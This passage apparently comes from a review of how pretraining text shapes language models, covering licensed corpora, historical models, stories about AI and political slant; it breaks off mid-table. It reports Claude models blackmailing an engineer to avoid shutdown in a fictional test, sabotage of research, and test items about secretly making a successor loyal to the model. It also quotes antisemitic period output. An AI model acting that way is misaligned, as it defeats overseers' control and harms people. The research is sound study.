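In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) measured how much this imbalance hurts a model's performance. Their Open License Corpus held 228 billion tokens and was 31% science, 26% code and 12% law, but only 1.3% books and 0.1% news. The Pile, a popular collection of the time that includes copyrighted text, was 14% books and 25% general web pages.

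They trained three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on successively larger parts of the corpus. The smallest part held only public-domain text, 86% of it law. The next added code, mathematics and technical chat under software licences, which made it 59% code. The full corpus added text whose licence requires crediting the author, such as Wikipedia and many research papers. They compared these models with Pythia, an open model of similar size trained on the Pile.

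The table shows perplexity on text held back from training. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Text predicted | Public domain only | Plus code and technical chat | Full open corpus | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Hacker News (technology forum) | 38.0 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
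| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Average of 14 kinds of text | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The model trained mostly on law predicted court opinions slightly better than Pythia did, but predicted product reviews very poorly. The later models also trained for longer, so some of their improvement comes from the amount of text rather than its variety. But the amount of text can't explain why court opinions became harder to predict as law's share fell, or why perplexity on Wikipedia nearly halved once Wikipedia was added to the training text. Emails and reviews became slightly harder to predict after the last addition, which included neither.

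Min and colleagues then checked whether the losses followed unfamiliar wording. For each kind of test text, they measured its n-gram overlap with the training text, meaning how many of its short word sequences also occurred there, and kept the figure for the most similar part of the corpus. The overlap averaged 17% for the open corpus and 28% for the Pile. They compared it with the relative gap between the second model and Pythia:

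relative gap = (second model's perplexity − Pythia's perplexity) ÷ second model's perplexity

By this formula, the gap is 3% for Hacker News and 48% for emails. The correlation between overlap and gap was −0.72, so the model fell further behind on text that shared fewer sequences with its training data. Overlap accounts for about half the variation in the gap. It also measures domain rather than genre, because two texts can share sequences through their subject as easily as through their style.

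SILO's remedy was to keep copyrighted text out of training but let the model consult it during use. The program stores a large collection of, say, news, and records for each position in it the model's internal representation of the preceding words and the word that came next. When the model has to predict a word, the program looks up the most similar stored positions and blends the words that followed them into the prediction:

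p(next word) = λ × p(next word | trained model) + (1 − λ) × p(next word | similar stored positions)

With this lookup, the second model's perplexity on news fell from 23.3 to 8.0, well below Pythia's. On modern books it fell only from 19.3 to 17.4, still above Pythia's 12.6. Its average perplexity over eight kinds of text fell from 19.0 to 12.0, closing 91% of the gap to Pythia's 11.3. Pasting a retrieved passage into the prompt closed only 27% of the gap.

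The 91% figure is generous because each test had its own store of matching text, and averaging lets a large gain on news offset a shortfall on books. Pythia was tested without a store, but it also improves when given one. The lookup supplies the missing genre when the model is used, so it helps only developers who have text in that genre.

### Larger open corpora

Two years later, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) described a collection of openly licensed text about nine times the size of SILO's. Its 30 sources include British parliamentary debates since 1918, patents back to 1782, 40 million pages of American court decisions, old library books, chat logs, web pages with Creative Commons licences, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. The speech recognition model Whisper produced the transcripts, so they may contain some phrases it invented.

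After filtering the text and adjusting each source's share, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens respectively. Overall, the models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but weren't limited to openly licensed text. Much of SILO's disadvantage in 2023 therefore came from the small amount and narrow range of open text that had been collected by then.

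In a controlled comparison, models trained on the Common Pile also outperformed models trained on three earlier open corpora, including SILO's and KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. This is consistent with variety helping, though the corpora differ in other ways, such as how much of their text is English. Comma matches Llama overall, but that doesn't show whether it does as well as Llama on emails and reviews, where SILO's models fell furthest behind.

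### Newspapers and novels in Norwegian

Researchers can measure the effect of excluding copyrighted text more directly by adding it back to the training data. In 2023, Norwegian rights-holders asked for compensation if developers trained on their work, and the Ministry of Culture told the National Library to find out how much that work contributes. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

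Researchers trained one model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included those works. Both models processed the same number of tokens. On 28 tasks grouped into nine skills, the second model's total score was 6.7% higher. However, the copyrighted works account for only 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The rest is mostly web pages, code and foreign-language text, which they added to keep each language's share the same.

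They also took the first model and continued its training on one kind of copyrighted text at a time.

| Text added | Total score | Change | Norwegian language | Translation | Variation and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 414.0 | | 38.3 | 41.6 | 59.7 |
| Newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% | 58.2 | 52.9 | 60.9 |
| Nonfiction books | 427.4 | +3.2% | 52.5 | 38.9 | 60.1 |
| Fiction books | 408.2 | −1.4% | 41.2 | 37.3 | 64.3 |
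| Books written in Norwegian | 427.9 | +3.4% | 53.0 | 38.9 | 60.8 |
| Books translated into Norwegian | 409.5 | −1.1% | 43.6 | 37.0 | 62.2 |

The paper calls fiction the only addition that lowered the total score, but its detailed scores show that translated books did too. This could be an effect of the distinctive style of translated text, or the translations may include more novels. The comparisons between kinds of text are more reliable than those with the original model, because that model did not get the same amount of further training on its old mixture.

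Most of the newspapers' advantage comes from the "Norwegian language" tests, which cover comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, and newspapers employ people to correct punctuation. Training on newspapers made the model worse at summarisation, reading comprehension and truthfulness. This may explain why Myntti and colleagues found news to be poor training text, since their benchmarks tested knowledge and common sense but not punctuation.

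Training on fiction lowered the model's total score but made its writing more varied. Variety counts for little in that score, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and of how well models understand plots.

The benefit of copyrighted text almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The totals were 480.3 without the copyrighted works and 483.0 with them. Either Mistral had already seen so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data already contained similar material, and the study's results don't show which.

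### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Some researchers restrict their corpora by date because they want a model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything earlier. They also trained a model of the same design, with the same amount of computation, on modern web pages from FineWeb.

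On standard tests, talkie did worse on average than its twin, mainly in knowledge. The two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Either the balance of subjects and genres or bad scanning could explain the other half. Texts from 1930 were published only on paper, so software had to read them from page images, and it often made mistakes. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" came out as "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts transcribed either by conventional scanning software or by people. With the same amount of computation, models learned only 30% as efficiently from the raw scans as from the human transcripts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

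That experiment isolates the damage from scanning because it holds the texts constant. In the comparison with the twin, the texts differ too, and nobody yet knows how much of talkie's remaining shortfall comes from what people wrote in 1930. Researchers could find out by adding scanning errors to the twin's web pages.

Talkie's corpus contains no computer programs, but models trained on pre-1931 text solved some simple programming problems when Levine and colleagues put a few example Python programs in the prompt. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct solutions were either single lines or small changes to an example, and models trained on the web did far better. Still, a model can evidently assemble a little of a new genre from patterns it learned elsewhere. The mixture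 formula doesn't allow for this, because it gives zero weight to a genre missing from the corpus, whatever the prompt.

### Old topics and old prose

A model trained on old text may fail a modern test because that text doesn't cover the subject or because the test's wording is too different from it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to separate these two causes. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of that text, and the rest comes from parliamentary debates, scientific papers, court proceedings and other sources.

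They started with HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage ends, and removed items that depended on anything later than 1800. This left 5,362 of 10,042 items, about cooking, fishing, animals and family life. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then rewrote some of these as if they dated from before 1800, keeping the activity and the difficulty the same. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewriting produced 2,048 items.

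| Model | Original items | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (text to 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing items on modern topics made almost no difference to the scores, except for a small gain by talkie. Rewriting the items raised the scores of all three historical models and lowered the scores of both modern ones, though talkie's gain was not statistically significant. TypewriterLM trailed Qwen3-4B by 30 points on the filtered items and by 14 on the rewritten ones. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 12 points to about one.

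This is persuasive because the models' results moved in opposite directions. If Claude had only made the items easier or harder, they should all have moved in the same direction. The test doesn't isolate style completely, because the rewriting also changed the setting, since a hearth is a different object from an oven. The two columns also cover different numbers of items, but a paired comparison on the same 2,048 items confirmed the changes for every model except talkie.

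This is consistent with the finding that anachronistic questions accounted for half of talkie's gap, because tests of knowledge depend far more than HellaSwag does on what had happened by the time the training text ended. HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict what happens next in everyday scenes, most of which people in 1800 would have recognised.

### Modern habits from post-training

Post-training on modern questions and answers would introduce modern style into a model trained only on old text. Levine and colleagues therefore made their first post-training examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias.

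After this, talkie still followed instructions poorly. They had it answer a range of requests, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and a larger Claude model. An earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters was writing "listicles", the numbered articles common on the modern web, after the stage in which Claude judged its answers. Claude had supplied no text for it to copy at that stage, so training on Claude's preferences was apparently enough to introduce a format that can hardly have been common in talkie's pretraining text.

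Luo and colleagues tried to keep such habits out of TypewriterLM by restricting the vocabulary of its training answers. They took passages from before 1913 and allowed each answer to use only words from its passage, plus a short list of function words. A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Some of the example conversations came from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with members' speeches used word for word as the assistant's replies.

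The restriction seems to have done little harm to the quality of the answers. Another model compared the better version of TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, whose developer had used freely written modern answers, and chose TypewriterLM's answer on 46.5% of 376 suitable prompts. A rule about words can't exclude every modern habit, such as answering in lists, because a list can consist entirely of old words. Modern models also wrote some of the questions and helped to select the examples. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the restriction made TypewriterLM's answers sound more like writing from 1913.

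### Period attitudes

Old text contains old opinions as well as old phrasing, and users may mistake a model's opinions for those of the period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions, rewritten as sentences to complete. One was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough to support them both. The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the 12. For example, talkie called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful".

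The researchers chose contested questions, mainly ones on which opinion has shifted over the decades, so ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how often the models disagree in general. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of answering it, so the researchers forced it to take a side.

They also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available polls. It agreed with the majority on five of the eight questions taken from Gallup surveys, barely better than guessing. Those surveys date from 1936 to 1969, after talkie's training text ends, so the mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way about what people thought in 1930. Even a perfect model of the surviving text would reflect only the views of the minority who wrote for print.

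Users may not make that allowance. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those assigned to talkie rated how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest at 5.49 out of 7 beforehand and 4.66 afterwards. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

A prompt can also determine which attitudes appear in the output. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued in the style of a serialised newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic analysis with invented statistics that contradicted each other, giving a province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, a total Jewish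 population of 82,000. Given the prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

The mixture formula would predict this, since the first phrase is typical of hostile commentary and the second of routine news. But these are single samples, and the first prompt names the topic. They show that a user can elicit such text, but they are weak evidence of how often it appears when nobody asks for it.

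### Imitating the past

Modern models are trained on a lot of old text, so they may be able to write like someone from 1884 without being trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by a nationalist physician. The model has to answer as that writer might have, and the researchers compare its answer with the original text.

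They scored some models by probability, marking a question correct if the model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Model, scored by probability | Filling gaps in a passage | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's twin, trained on the web | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
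| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Talkie beat its web-trained twin on all three, and the two differ only in their training text. The web model scored low because it defaults to modern English, and it assigns many of the wrong answers, which are in modern English, a higher probability than real Victorian prose. Further training on period text quadrupled Qwen's score for filling gaps but did not improve its knowledge, so it apparently learned the style of the period without learning more facts about it.

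Ranking given answers is a different skill from writing one, and in a second test the models wrote their own answers. Claude judged the content on a scale set so that authentic answers to the harder questions would average 90. Because Claude was the judge, the researchers left out Anthropic's own models. Two small classifiers judged the style. One estimated the date of the writing, and the other estimated how closely it resembled real historical text rather than a machine's imitation.

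| Model, writing freely | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before post-training | 1.5 | 12.6 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, after post-training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned by the researchers | 38.9 | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
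| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

(All scores are out of 100.)

The newest general models write far better content than talkie, as expected given their greater capability. They also match the requested date more accurately. When asked for text from 1884, GPT-6 Astra usually produces something the classifier dates to within four years of that. Training on a whole century of prose does not particularly teach a model to separate the decades, and talkie's writing tends to sound later than the requested date, probably because more of its training text comes from the later years.

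Modern models do use the context they are given. GPT-5.4's score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers attached the wrong contexts to the questions. But Underwood and colleagues found that the writing still read as pastiche. Characters in imitated novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are too pious. The models overuse the features that mark old prose. Luo and colleagues' rewritten HellaSwag items also came from a modern model and may exaggerate in the same way, so authentic old prose might have given somewhat different scores.

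Reasoning models can often tell that their own answers are less authentic. Given a choice between an authentic answer and their own low-scoring one, they picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Fine-tuning can largely remove a modern model's usual style. It raised GPT-4.1's authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4, but lowered its score for filling gaps by more than 26 points.

Talkie's two rows show that post-training barely changed the larger model's authenticity score, although Claude's judging may have led an earlier version to write listicles. Post-training also greatly improved the larger model's date fidelity, presumably because the model could now follow a request for a particular year. The authenticity score was already low before any modern model had influenced talkie's writing, so part of what the classifier detects must come from something other than a modern assistant's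 style, perhaps from how language models generate text in general.

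## Pretraining on stories and reports about AI

The historical models completed sentences with opinions from their period. An assistant also makes decisions, such as whether to report a fault in its own work, and its training text may affect those too. The web has many accounts of AI systems that lie to people or resist being switched off, some in novels and films and others in research papers that warn of the danger. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues aims other than those intended by the people responsible for it. Turner (2025) suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained on predictions of misaligned AI may come to fulfil them, and urged developers to test this.

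The idea depends on two assumptions from the first section: that an assistant's decisions work like continuations of texts about similar situations, and that this pattern survives post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related proposal, the persona selection model. On this account, a model learns to write many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. Documents about AI would affect which characters the model associates with that role.

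### Filtering and adding documents

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compares language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a last stage of pretraining with longer and better documents.

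For one model, the researchers removed such text with a keyword filter. The filter dropped any page with a term like "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. They preferred removing unrelated pages to missing relevant ones. For example, the filter dropped a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, in which the guest imagines a war between humans and an equally intelligent species.

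For two other models, the researchers kept the web text and added documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. Each document describes an AI in a dilemma, what it does, and why it rejects the alternative. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Both sets include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

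The test consists of 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to comply. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and swap the order of the answers. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

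Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. The researchers based the added documents on these questions, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and were not used for the added documents.

### Scores before and after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment scores, so lower is better. In the last two columns, the prompt described the model either as an AI assistant or as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one.

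| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after (AI assistant) | Article questions, after (helpful, honest, harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
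| Bad AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good AI added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the score on article questions from 45% to 9%, and most of that advantage remained after post-training. These documents worked just as well on the textbook questions. Filtering helped less. Documents about badly behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining, raised the score on article questions by six points and made no real difference on the textbook questions.

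Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout pretraining scored lower than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away when a model has already been trained on many examples of it. But when they added these documents only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens, the score rose to 73.5% and stayed above the ordinary model's after post-training. The timing may matter a great deal, or results may vary between training runs. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

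The good documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. The model trained on them throughout fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, the test of physical tasks.

### What the questions measure

The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. A model that always chose the first answer would also score 50%, because every question appears in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score may reflect the lack of a firm preference more than a preference for misconduct. The filtered model's lower score is the best evidence that natural text about AI does some harm, but the filter also removed a lot of harmless text about computing.

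The right answers are also easy to recognise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. In many questions, the good option is to report a problem to the humans in charge, and the added documents often end that way. A small model could learn to pick that option without learning much about how to act. The textbook questions are only a partial check on this, because the same model wrote them in the same format.

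Other tests suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. The added documents hardly changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them, including the one trained on the good documents, began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. But the differences between the models remained after about 700 million tokens of harmless further training on code and multiple-choice questions.

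All of these results concern what models said they would do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, and that their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs.

### Fiction and non-fiction

The experiment changed what the models read about one topic in many genres at once. The added documents include science fiction and mock research papers, and Tice and colleagues did not report separate results for each genre.

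The researchers also tried two collections made up entirely of stories. One was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other featured a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol, and during the test the researchers told the model that it was that character. Both did much worse than the documents about dilemmas. This doesn't show that fiction is less effective, because the stories also rarely involved the high-stakes situations in the test and devoted many words to scenery, plot and other characters. The researchers suggest that the main documents may have worked better because they resembled the test questions.

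So the experiment did not isolate genre. A fairer comparison would be to train one model on stories and another on reports about the same dilemmas, with the same outcomes and word count. Tice and colleagues have released their documents, so other researchers could sort them by form and run this comparison.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a closer comparison of form. The researchers wanted to teach models the contents of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its assistant should behave. They trained some models on documents about the constitution and others on the same material rewritten as a user's questions and an assistant's answers. The documents taught the facts better, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about the model's values.

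### Claude and science fiction

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test where the model reads a company's emails and learns that the engineer, who is about to shut it down, is having an affair. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, with no use of tools such as email. The researchers think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They consider science fiction the most likely source of that expectation.

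Anthropic's public statement was firmer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, narrowed the claim to stories.

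The evidence for the explanation is indirect. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had linked good conduct to a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented stories about AI that follows the constitution, together with other documents about the constitution. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories of characters handling difficult conversations calmly reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone.

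This shows that stories can improve conduct in a written scenario, but not that other stories caused the original problem, since training can correct a behavior without reversing its cause. A dataset with no stories also reduced misconduct on three such tests, from 22% to about 1%. It contained only three million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. To test directly whether the science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to retrain a model without those stories, or trace the blackmail to particular documents with a method such as influence functions.

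Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They aimed for psychologically healthy characters, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. Adding the stories also added training text, so this experiment didn't isolate the effect of fiction either.

### Tests on larger models

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a model similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but not safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

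On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together and much better overall. The pattern disappeared in tests that resembled the documents less. On five of seven chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. The copy trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model worked as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that might lead it to cheat.

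On every chat test, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the documents behaved. OpenAI also notes that about 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, though Tice and colleagues had obtained large effects from 500 million in a smaller model.

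OpenAI and Anthropic both used reinforcement learning but reached different conclusions, possibly because they rewarded different things. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that their improvement survived reinforcement learning, rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. Anthropic's documents also described the character of a particular assistant, which its later training reinforced.

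In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how later training interacts with such documents in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers that maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

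| Documents | Followed the documents' motive after neutral examples | After 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined the model's choices when later training didn't specify the motive, which supports the idea that pretraining text can affect conduct. But 164 contrary examples were enough to override the charter. The model trained on them still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that wasn't. Tests like Tice and colleagues' could therefore miss a change in a model's choices, because its stated principles can stay the same.

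A model also needs to apply principles to cases its later training doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when they also removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

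AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that stories in pretraining text will matter less as developers devote a larger share of their computation to post-training. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues used as a source for their questions. The group concedes it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computation to its share of influence on a model's values. In the charter experiment, a tiny amount of later training had a large effect when it addressed the choice directly, which supports the group's conclusion for a different reason.

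### Political slant

Researchers had asked a similar question about political opinions before chatbots became common assistants. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six collections of similar size. Each collection contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or the discussion site Reddit. The researchers then measured how much the models agreed with 62 political statements and used the results to place each model on a social and an economic scale from −10 to 10.

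Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the direction it leaned. RoBERTa's largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved it from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, but most shifts were small. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, while news moved it by 0.64. The Reddit and news text covered the same range of political leanings but not the same topics. Feng and colleagues suspect that Reddit had more effect on social views because its users argue more about social issues.

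They next trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The table shows each version's score out of 100, by the group that the speech targeted.

| Text added in pretraining | Black people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
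| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting hate speech against Black people and women. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four for men. The differences are mostly one to three points. They show that slant can carry over into another task after further training, though not strongly or very consistently.

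More recent work has found the same link in larger models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the political stances in open models' training text correlated strongly with the stances the models took. The correlation was present in most models before post-training and persisted afterwards. This doesn't prove that the text caused the stances, but an experiment on state media offers some causal evidence.

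Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. After only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. In an example from Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the original model said that China was an autocracy when asked whether it was one. After 64,000 state-scripted documents, the model called China a democratic country and used the official phrase "people's democracy".

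State news has a recognisable style, but the model had also adopted its claims. The effect appeared in other languages too, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, so the model was not just repeating Chinese phrases. As with the documents about AI, however, the added text combined a genre with a message. Training on neutral news in the same official style would help separate their effects.

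Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese-language answer about China more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. These comparisons give weaker evidence about training text than retraining would. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and its developer's moderation policies, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

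## How genre effects are detected and traced to their source

Most investigators can't retrain the model they are studying, as Waight and colleagues couldn't with commercial models. Some have only its outputs. Others also have its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), its weights and training text, or enough computing power to retrain it.

### Measuring style from outputs

Biber developed multidimensional analysis in 1988 to compare registers by their grammar. A researcher counts 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, pronouns and nouns, in many texts. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in fiction and rare in contracts. Biber interpreted each group as a dimension of style, and he took the group in this example to measure how narrative a text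 is. Another of his six dimensions runs from "involved" text, which is personal and interactive, to "informational" text, which is dense with nouns.

To place a text on a dimension, the researcher first converts each rate to a common scale, then adds the features typical of one end and subtracts those typical of the other:

z = (rate in the text − average rate in a reference corpus) ÷ standard deviation of that rate

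score = sum of z for features at one end − sum of z for features at the other end

Suppose an investigator gives a model the first half of a personal letter and compares the model's ending with the real one. The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words for three features of the involved–informational dimension.

| Feature | Average text | Standard deviation | Real ending | Model's ending | z, real | z, model |
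|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
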